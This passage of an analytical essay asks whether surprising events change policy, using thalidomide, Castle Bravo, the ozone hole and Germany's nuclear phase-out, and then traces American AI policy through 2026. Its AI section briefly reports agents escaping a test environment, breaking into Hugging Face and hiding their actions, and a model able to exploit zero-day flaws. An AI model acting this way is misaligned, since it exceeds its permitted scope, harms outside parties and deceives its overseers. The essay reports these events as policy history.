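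For the companies selling the drug, this was an unlisted development. Some specialists already knew that a drug could cross the placenta and affect a fetus. One of them, Frances Kelsey, had worked on the question during the Second World War. She received the American application for thalidomide at the FDA in September 1960 and sent it back because the evidence was poor. When a British medical journal linked the drug to nerve damage in early 1961, she asked the company to show that it was safe in pregnancy. She made this request months before Lenz's announcement, although she hadn't predicted the malformations.

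The drug reached Americans anyway. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the applicant had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for a supposed clinical trial, and that about 20,000 patients took them. Swann counts about 17 affected American babies, about 10 of them because of the trial. Morris Udall's *Thalidomide* (1962), a newsletter to his Arizona constituents, pointed out that this distribution was legal.

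Even so, the news had no effect on the bill for eight months. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen the malformed babies in Europe, told the FDA and then Congress about them in the spring of 1962. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but interest died down. In July, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. The danger had been public knowledge since November, but the *Post* story added an American heroine and a narrow escape, and within weeks it had national attention.

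Kennedy warned people in August to check their medicine cabinets, and he signed the law in October after both houses had passed it unanimously. Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) attributed the law to the shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation, and predicted that prices would not fall. The *New York Times* headline, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, went on to report the defeat of Kefauver's plan to lower prices. The licensing scheme had also been dropped.

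The new law only partly addressed the harm thalidomide had caused. Its requirement that drugs be effective would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative, and Kelsey had already blocked it under the old safety rule. The law did tighten control of clinical trials, through which most of the American victims had been exposed to the drug. Its requirement for animal tests was a more doubtful response. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026), which argues against the whole system of animal testing, points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals.

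Britain responded to the same disaster differently, by setting up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" system for reporting adverse reactions, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of another drug. American legislators were working from Kefauver's draft and kept the parts they could present as protection for patients.

The change has lasted for more than sixty years, and randomised trials became the standard evidence for a new drug. Critics blame the law for slowing the development of medicines. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it, although those figures don't show how many of the missing drugs would have worked. In 1984 Congress lengthened patents to compensate companies for the time that approval takes, so, as Wilkening observes, a campaign against drug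 patents had indirectly led to longer ones.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was about 15 megatons.

The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lighter form of the metal, it produces tritium, which then fuses with the deuterium. But about 60% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. A fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore produced much more tritium than the designers expected, and the extra neutrons also split more of the uranium around the fuel. Writers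 on risk often cite the episode when discussing the chance that a calculation is wrong.

The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says the exact reason for the miscalculation is still classified. But the Castle Romeo test, four weeks after Bravo, supports the usual explanation. Romeo used natural lithium, which is more than 90% lithium-7, and yielded 11 megatons. Before Bravo, Romeo's designers had expected about 4 megatons.

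The people running the test were less surprised by the yield than most accounts suggest. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, found that the designers had calculated 15 megatons as the highest possible yield and had sent the figure to the task force on 18 February. That yield was a known possibility given too little weight, but the lithium-7 reaction that produced it wasn't listed as a possibility, and public records don't settle whether anyone had described the reaction before. William Ogle, who commanded the scientists, set the distances for aircraft by a limit above 15 megatons, which protected the aircrews even though he apparently knew nothing about the reaction.

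The fallout did more political damage than the yield, and the forecasters had made a separate mistake about it. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even at 6 megatons, because a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of about the same height and width. The forecasters had not allowed for enough fallout from the part of the cloud in the stratosphere. They had some evidence for their forecast. Ivy Mike, an earlier American hydrogen bomb, had yielded 10.4 megatons in 1952 and left puzzlingly little contamination, as if most of the debris had stayed in the upper atmosphere. Scientists had also scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada and predicted that the inhabited atolls would be well outside the danger area. Bravo turned out to be nearly 14,000 times as powerful as that explosion.

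Before Ivy Mike, planners worried that the test might cause a tsunami or raise dust that cooled the planet, and they moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Neither fear came true. Before Bravo, they did not evacuate the people of Rongelap, about 110 miles away.

Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and Ristvet worked at a defence agency. They defend the task force on several points, but their conclusion about the fallout is unflattering to it, because that conclusion implies that a correct forecast of the yield would not have saved the islanders.

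The United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of its own servicemen, but took two days to reach Rongelap. Officials blamed a change in the wind, although the wind forecast had been about as accurate as such forecasts could be. They might have kept the episode quiet if a Japanese tuna boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, had not been fishing 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep spies away rather than to protect health. The boat's 23 crew members came home on 14 March with radiation sickness, and one died in September.

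The public reacted immediately. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made things worse at a press conference by confirming that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing, and the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations. But American policy didn't change. At the end of April the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against a moratorium because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union might cheat. The government made the danger area ten times larger, continued the tests, and paid Japan $2 million in January 1955.

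The United States changed direction four years later. By then, Adlai Stevenson had called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests in his 1956 presidential campaign and lost heavily, and scientists had found radioactive strontium in milk and human bones. In 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, and experts from both sides agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests, and the two countries and Britain stopped testing that November. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

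The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both governments a reason to try again. They still couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty of August 1963 banned only explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Bravo helped start the movement for a ban, but too much happened in the following nine years to credit it alone with the treaty. Strontium from other tests would probably have caused a similar outcry somewhat later. Bravo's influence is clearer in what the treaty covered. The treaty dealt with fallout, the danger Bravo had made famous, and left governments free to develop new weapons through underground tests. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. None of the three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since. France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980.

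### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to another particle, and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

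The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but concern then faded as forecasts of ozone loss fell. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16%. By 1984, its estimate was 2% to 4%, and it expected the loss to build up over many decades.

Diplomats were already negotiating by then. In March 1985, twenty states and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to sharing information but set no limits on CFCs. The United States and several allies had wanted to restrict how companies used the gases. The Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its own factories had plenty to spare. The delegates put off the argument and agreed to aim for a binding protocol by 1987.

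Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had been falling sharply every spring. The October level had dropped by more than a third since the late 1950s, a decline unlike anything models had predicted.

The models left out the chemical reactions that occur on polar clouds. In most of the stratosphere, chlorine soon ends up in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that do not destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, however, strong winds isolate the air over the continent, and it gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. The two compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. In spring, the returning sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy most of the ozone at some altitudes within weeks. Susan Solomon and colleagues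 proposed this mechanism in 1986.

The ozone hole was an unconceived development, since nobody seems to have described such a collapse before instruments recorded it, but measurements of it were available before the British paper came out. Shigeru Chubachi recorded very low ozone values at a Japanese Antarctic station in 1982 and presented them at a conference in Greece in 1984, where they attracted little notice. An American satellite also recorded the hole, but NASA's software flagged the lowest readings as probable errors, and its scientists were still checking them when the British paper was published.

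In September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required most of them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998. The negotiators relied on global models and set aside the ozone hole, because scientists still disagreed about its cause. Some thought that air currents or the solar cycle might explain it. In his book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, rejected the common account that scientists simply found a hole and governments closed it.

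The dates support Benedick's account. The delegates had chosen 1987 as their target before the British paper appeared. The evidence that convinced most scientists came from aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987, and NASA announced the findings two weeks after the signing. The agreement also had other causes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 because rules that applied to everyone would create a market for the substitutes it could make. American officials had calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the new rules would cost.

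Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the ozone hole mattered more than the negotiators admitted. She thought it made people take the possibility of sudden, unpredicted damage seriously, which helped those who wanted to act before the science was complete. The size of the cuts is some evidence for her view. The models of the time projected only modest ozone losses if countries froze their emissions, so delegates who fully trusted the models would have had little reason to agree to halve emissions.

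Both accounts can be partly right, since the negotiators could have kept the hole off their formal agenda while still reading about it in the newspaper. The hole probably didn't cause the negotiations, but it may well have made the outcome stricter. Later events are much less disputed. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists found that ozone was declining outside Antarctica as well, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production altogether, through a treaty they had designed to be tightened as the evidence changed.

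Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. The protocol continued a policy that the United States had begun in the 1970s, but it was a reversal for European governments, which had resisted cuts in 1985 and accepted a 50% reduction in 1987.

### Germany after Fukushima

A 2002 German law required the country's nuclear power stations to close in stages, by about the early 2020s. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government reversed that policy in 2010. On 28 October, parliament voted to let the 17 reactors run longer, the oldest by 8 years and the rest by 14.

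On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. On 14 March Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives. The next day she announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months, but they never reopened. On 30 June the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

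The accident itself was an underweighted development. In 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand, but had put off acting on it. German officials had also long recognised the possibility of a meltdown, which they called "residual risk", but they had not expected an accident on the other side of the world to end their policy in a weekend.

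German engineers learned little from the accident about their own reactors, which face no comparable earthquakes or tsunamis. The government asked its Reactor Safety Commission to review them, and in May the commission reported that they were generally robust and found no technical need to close them all at once. A separate ethics commission, whose members included a sociologist and two bishops, recommended ending nuclear power within a decade, and the government took its advice.

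Merkel, who had trained as a physicist, told parliament that she had accepted the residual risk because she didn't believe it would become real in a country with Japan's technology and standards. Sceptics noted that her party faced an election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March. Her party lost power there, and the state got Germany's first Green premier. She may have had both motives. The decision was also easier than it looked from abroad, because polls had shown a majority against the extension, large crowds had marched against it in 2010, and the government could reuse the plan from 2002.

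Other governments saw the same pictures and made different choices:

- Britain's chief nuclear inspector concluded that there was no reason to restrict the country's reactors, and the government went on planning new ones.
- The United States licensed two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012.
- China stopped approving new plants and resumed in the autumn of 2012.
- Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors but let the existing ones continue.
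- Italians voted overwhelmingly against a plan to return to nuclear power, which they had already rejected after Chernobyl.
- Japan's government announced in 2012 that it would end nuclear power by the 2030s, and its successor dropped the plan within months.

A forecaster who knew only how dangerous each country's reactors were would have predicted these decisions poorly. Each country's earlier disputes over nuclear power predict them better, at least in Germany and Italy. This is consistent with the finding from the Iraq war that an event tends to strengthen people who already have a plan, although it is much easier to see which plan mattered once the decision is known.

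The German phase-out survived several changes of government. After Russia cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running for a few extra months, then closed them in April 2023. Other phase-outs have been less durable. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to end nuclear power and repealed it in 2025.

The brief extension of 2010 also shows that relying on a policy shortly before it is reversed can be expensive. Some power companies had invested in their reactors because of the extension. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that they deserved compensation for investments made between the vote in October 2010 and the suspension in March 2011 that the phase-out had made worthless. The government settled with the companies in 2021 for about €2.4 billion, most of it for electricity they had lost the right to produce.

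### Surprises that changed no policy

These four cases are famous because policy changed. A historian who starts with an important law and looks backwards for its cause will usually find a dramatic event, but will miss the equally dramatic events that did not change policy.

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area without telling the public why. The US Central Intelligence Agency had reports of an accident within a few years but didn't publish them. When the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989. It ranks one level below Chernobyl and Fukushima on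 the international scale for nuclear accidents, yet no country is known to have changed its nuclear policy because of it.

Castle Romeo is a milder example. Its yield exceeded the original forecast by an even larger factor than Bravo's, but hardly anyone outside the field has heard of it. This is partly because the designers had raised their estimate after Bravo, so the result was less of a shock.

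Thalidomide itself nearly belongs on this list in the United States. The facts were available to American newspapers from November 1961, and the reports in the spring of 1962 had no effect. If Kefauver's staff had not gone to the *Washington Post*, Americans might now remember the drug as a foreign tragedy, and his bill might have died in committee.

The historical record can make serious surprises seem more likely to change policy than they are. Suppose that 100 serious surprises occur and 10 of them change policy. If historians cover 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 that did not, someone who reads all 18 histories will conclude that half of serious surprises change policy, when the true figure is one in ten.

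The same bias affects conclusions about causes. In three of the four cases, officials already had something to work from: Kefauver's bill, the agreement in Vienna to write a protocol, and the German law of 2002. After Bravo there was no draft treaty, and a ban took more than nine years. Many prepared proposals never become law, however, and without knowing how many of them failed despite a suitable crisis, nobody can say how much preparation speeds up policy change. Bravo also differed from the other cases because a test ban needed the agreement of two hostile powers that each suspected the other of cheating.

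A fairer method is to choose the events before looking at what followed them. A researcher could take every nuclear accident above a certain severity, or every drug withdrawn for safety reasons in a given period, and count how many led to a change in the law within five years. Birkland's work on disasters is closer to this method because he began with types of event rather than famous laws. The method still depends on someone having recorded the event. A list of nuclear accidents compiled from published sources before 1976 would have left out Mayak.

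## American AI policy from January 2025 to December 2026

Following one government through a fixed period avoids some of the bias towards famous cases, because the history has to include surprises that changed little. In the United States, the surprises in the two years from January 2025 included an AI model with alarming hacking abilities, a break-in by AI agents that nobody had told to attack, and an espionage scandal at the leading chip company. Observers disagree about whether the government changed direction in response.

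### Deregulation in 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its requirement to share safety test results (PPC Land, 2026). The election caused this reversal, and no later reversal has a clearer cause. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the repeal.

Policy continued in the same direction for the rest of the year. The White House's summary of the period, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists a July 2025 plan to remove regulations that held the industry back and an order from the same month against federal use of AI models with ideological biases.

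On 11 December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband grant. No single event seems to have triggered it. The administration said it wanted to spare companies the cost of complying with many different state laws, but a stated reason is weak evidence of a motive. The order extended existing policy rather than reversing it.

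An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at every stage. But the threat of lawsuits can lead a state to change its law without a court victory. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mostly on notices, and EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the replacement, although Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025.

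### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company claimed that the model could, at a user's direction, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, to its own select group.

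*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the government's reaction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. Federal agencies rushed to get access to the model. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. That would have been a true reversal for an administration that had spent a year removing rules, but it did not adopt the idea after technology companies and other White House officials objected.

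The White House prepared a milder order and invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. It then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump explained that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter writer binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. He signed a revised version on 2 June, with no public ceremony.

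The most discussed part is section 3, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in this order:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
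3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order never mentions Mythos, but several of its features suggest that the model prompted it. A model is covered based only on its hacking ability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify it. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws, which is an odd choice unless officials were worried about banks. The trusted partner arrangement closely resembles Project Glasswing. If general public unease had been the main cause, the order would probably have addressed jobs or data centres, which Americans were also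 worried about.

What would have happened without Mythos is less certain, but the government would probably have faced the same problem a little later, because OpenAI had a similar model ready almost at once. The new capability caused the problem, and Anthropic happened to announce it first.

There is also good evidence that lobbying changed the text, but only a small part of it. The signed order is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a consulting role. CSIS attributes the delay both to opposition from technology executives and to the doubts of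 Trump and his senior advisers. Since the executives and the president used the same argument about China, outsiders can't tell whether the executives persuaded him or merely agreed with him. The scheme was already voluntary in the draft, so the executives' objections in late May didn't cause that.

### How much the June order changed

On the day of the signing, Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. PPC Land wrote that policy had returned to its starting point in 17 months. Democratic Senator Mark Warner told reporters that the administration had found it needed to redo something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year", according to Newsday.

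CSIS reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach". It doubted that the order would change much in practice about how developers dealt with the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department test their models for national security risks before release, and the order mostly extended that practice to more agencies. CSIS criticised this continuity, but the White House promoted it in a fact sheet that presents the order as the latest step in a policy that began in January 2025.

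These accounts use different baselines. Scientific American compared the order with the administration's earlier attitude. The president had refused to slow AI companies at all, and was now asking them to wait for up to a month. CSIS compared the order with what companies were already doing and with the licensing scheme Hassett had suggested in the spring, and it looks modest next to either.

CSIS's reading fits the definition of a policy reversal better. The Commerce Department was arranging tests before release, so the administration had not been discouraging them. The comparison with Biden is also loose, because his order required reports, while Trump's lets developers refuse.

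But CSIS probably understates how much the order changed inside the government. The order gave agencies firm deadlines, most of them on 2 July, which *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists task by task. The order also made the NSA responsible for judging how dangerous a model is. A later president who wanted compulsory review would already have the tests and the threshold. For now, the order has no effect on a company that declines to take part.

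Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, which suggests that they expected little trouble from it. But companies sometimes welcome real constraints, as DuPont did with limits on CFCs, so the praise doesn't settle whether the order is one.

Outsiders can't easily check how the review has worked because the administration kept its framework confidential. The agencies had 60 days to design the framework with the developers. On 9 September a coalition used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it. Officials were still discussing tests under the order in November, so the scheme had not lapsed.

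In mid-June there was a dispute over Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, and the model was suspended. The June order gives the government no power to stop a developer from offering a model, so the suspension is not evidence of what the order could compel. It is also weak evidence of a change in policy, because stopping one model doesn't commit the government to anything about the next one. A general rule would have made such a commitment, but by mid-November the administration had not announced even a duty to report incidents.

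Meanwhile, the campaign against state laws continued unchanged after Mythos appeared. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under that statement, federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no such authority. The administration would probably have let this campaign slow down if it had changed its mind about regulation in June.

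### OpenAI's agents and the September accord

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the agents were pursuing a goal people had set them in a test, but escaped the test environment and attacked a real company. Investigators later found that nearly 700 agents had taken part and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them.

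The June order, which had been in force for only a few weeks, was a poor fit for this incident. It directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which assumes a person with criminal intent, but here OpenAI's agents did the damage. They did it during testing, whereas the order's voluntary review takes place shortly before a model's release to outside partners.

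Even so, the president did not respond to the disclosure for about two months. In September, pressure also came from inside the industry. An Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that the race between AI companies was unsafe. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

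Trump at first dismissed the warnings, telling a technology summit in Los Angeles by phone that they were "all a hoax", though he conceded that "we have to be careful". On 19 September he promised to create an "AI Force" and refused to allow a slowdown, in remarks covered by CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026).

Ten days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a partisan outlet's report, quotes the clauses at length:

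- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The accord created no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also has no common auditor or agreed testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the signing the vice president praised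 the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The same day, Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

The break-ins clearly influenced the accord. Its first layer includes a promise to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which companies would have had little reason to put in writing a year earlier. But other causes also fit the timing. The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay and five weeks before the midterm elections, when polls showed wide unhappiness with Trump's handling of AI. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 57% of Americans thought he had handled it poorly and 23% thought he had handled it well.

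The most plausible explanation is that the incidents made some response necessary and the companies supplied its content. Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered outside evaluation, so the government could adopt it quickly and without opposition. The companies' other request, for a slower pace, failed, much like the pricing provisions of Kefauver's drug bill.

### Threats in October, relief in November

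On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Defense Department, became vice chair, and the chairman of the FTC also joined. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found it striking that the task force did not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The June order had given that agency a part in most of the order's main tasks.

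In its first public act, on 9 October, the task force responded directly to another breach disclosed by Anthropic. It declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. The task force formally adopted its charter the following week, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and began work with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

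The legal force of the threat was much less clear. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, explains that the task force did not specify the consequences. Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, favoured existing liability law over new rules, and Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. But the courts have few precedents for damage by AI agents. A model's behaviour depends on both the company that built it and the customer who deploys it, and the law has not settled how to divide blame between them. Legal experts also doubted that existing law was strong enough for the government to hold anyone to account.

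On 12 November the task force met again and discussed relief from liability. News reports disagree about who would receive it. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed official, that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Bloomberg called this a shift from threats to incentives. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) described it as relief for AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

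Two other reports describe relief for the victims. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, drawing on a government spokesperson's statement, describes relief for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks on themselves. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes the task force on organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", a phrase that can only describe the companies under attack.

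Whether November was a reversal depends on whom the relief covers. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and empties a regional bank's customer database. A regulator could punish the bank for weak security, the developer for losing control of the agent, or both. If the relief covers only the bank, the October threat to developers still stands. If it also covers the developer, the government has gone back on a warning it gave five weeks earlier.

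The version about victims is more likely, because the task force's own words support it. Michael was also still working on standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, which would be odd if the task force had decided to leave developers alone. Some overlap is possible, because an AI company can also be a victim, as Hugging Face was.

The reason for the change is uncertain. The unnamed official argued that the old standards for punishing companies after a cyberattack might be out of date and might stop them from sharing information, but this argument applied equally in October. The subject had some urgency because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. The elections had taken place nine days earlier, but the reports do not connect them to the decision.

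### The midterm elections and a scandal at Nvidia

On 3 November Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Three days after the election, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would turn down the wealth it brings (Hindustan Times, *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*). At about the same time, the Justice Department set up its own task force on crimes involving advanced AI, which targets people who misuse the technology.

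A different surprise was changing policy on computer chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration had agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors.

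Within a month of the first story, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist and issued a rule aimed at closing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The scandal very probably caused the blacklisting, since officials had already investigated Megaspeed for months without blacklisting it. It is less certain that the scandal led to the rental rule, which came out 18 days after the story broke. Officials rarely draft a technical trade rule that fast, so they may have had it ready.

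Chip export policy came closer to a real reversal in 2026 than any other part of AI policy, and neither a new AI ability nor an AI accident caused this. The direction was predictable, as in the Iraq case, because members of Congress who wanted tighter controls had several bills waiting.

### What the documents require

On 3 December the task force met the six companies again and they agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The task force and the companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about encryption pose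 no immediate and widespread threat.

The table compares what each document has obliged the government and the developers to do.

| Document | Duties for the government | Duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Collect reports and write guidance | Report on the largest models and share safety tests |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Challenge state AI laws and withhold some broadband money | None |
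| Order of 2 June 2026 | Strengthen its networks, share software flaws, test models for hacking ability | None, but they may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Order of 29 September 2026 | Use the term "Super Intelligence" and propose a definition | None |
| Accord of 29 September and dates of 3 December 2026 | None | None in law, but six companies promise controls and audits |
| Task force statement, 9 October 2026 | None | "Must" disclose incidents, with no new law behind the word |
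| Task force recommendation, 12 November 2026 | None, but agencies have encouragement to hold back enforcement | None |

Only the first row contains a new legal duty for developers, and Trump removed it on his first day. Every binding instruction since then has been directed at the government's own agencies. By this measure, federal policy reversed once, in January 2025. Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in changed what the government asks for, but gave it no new enforcement powers.

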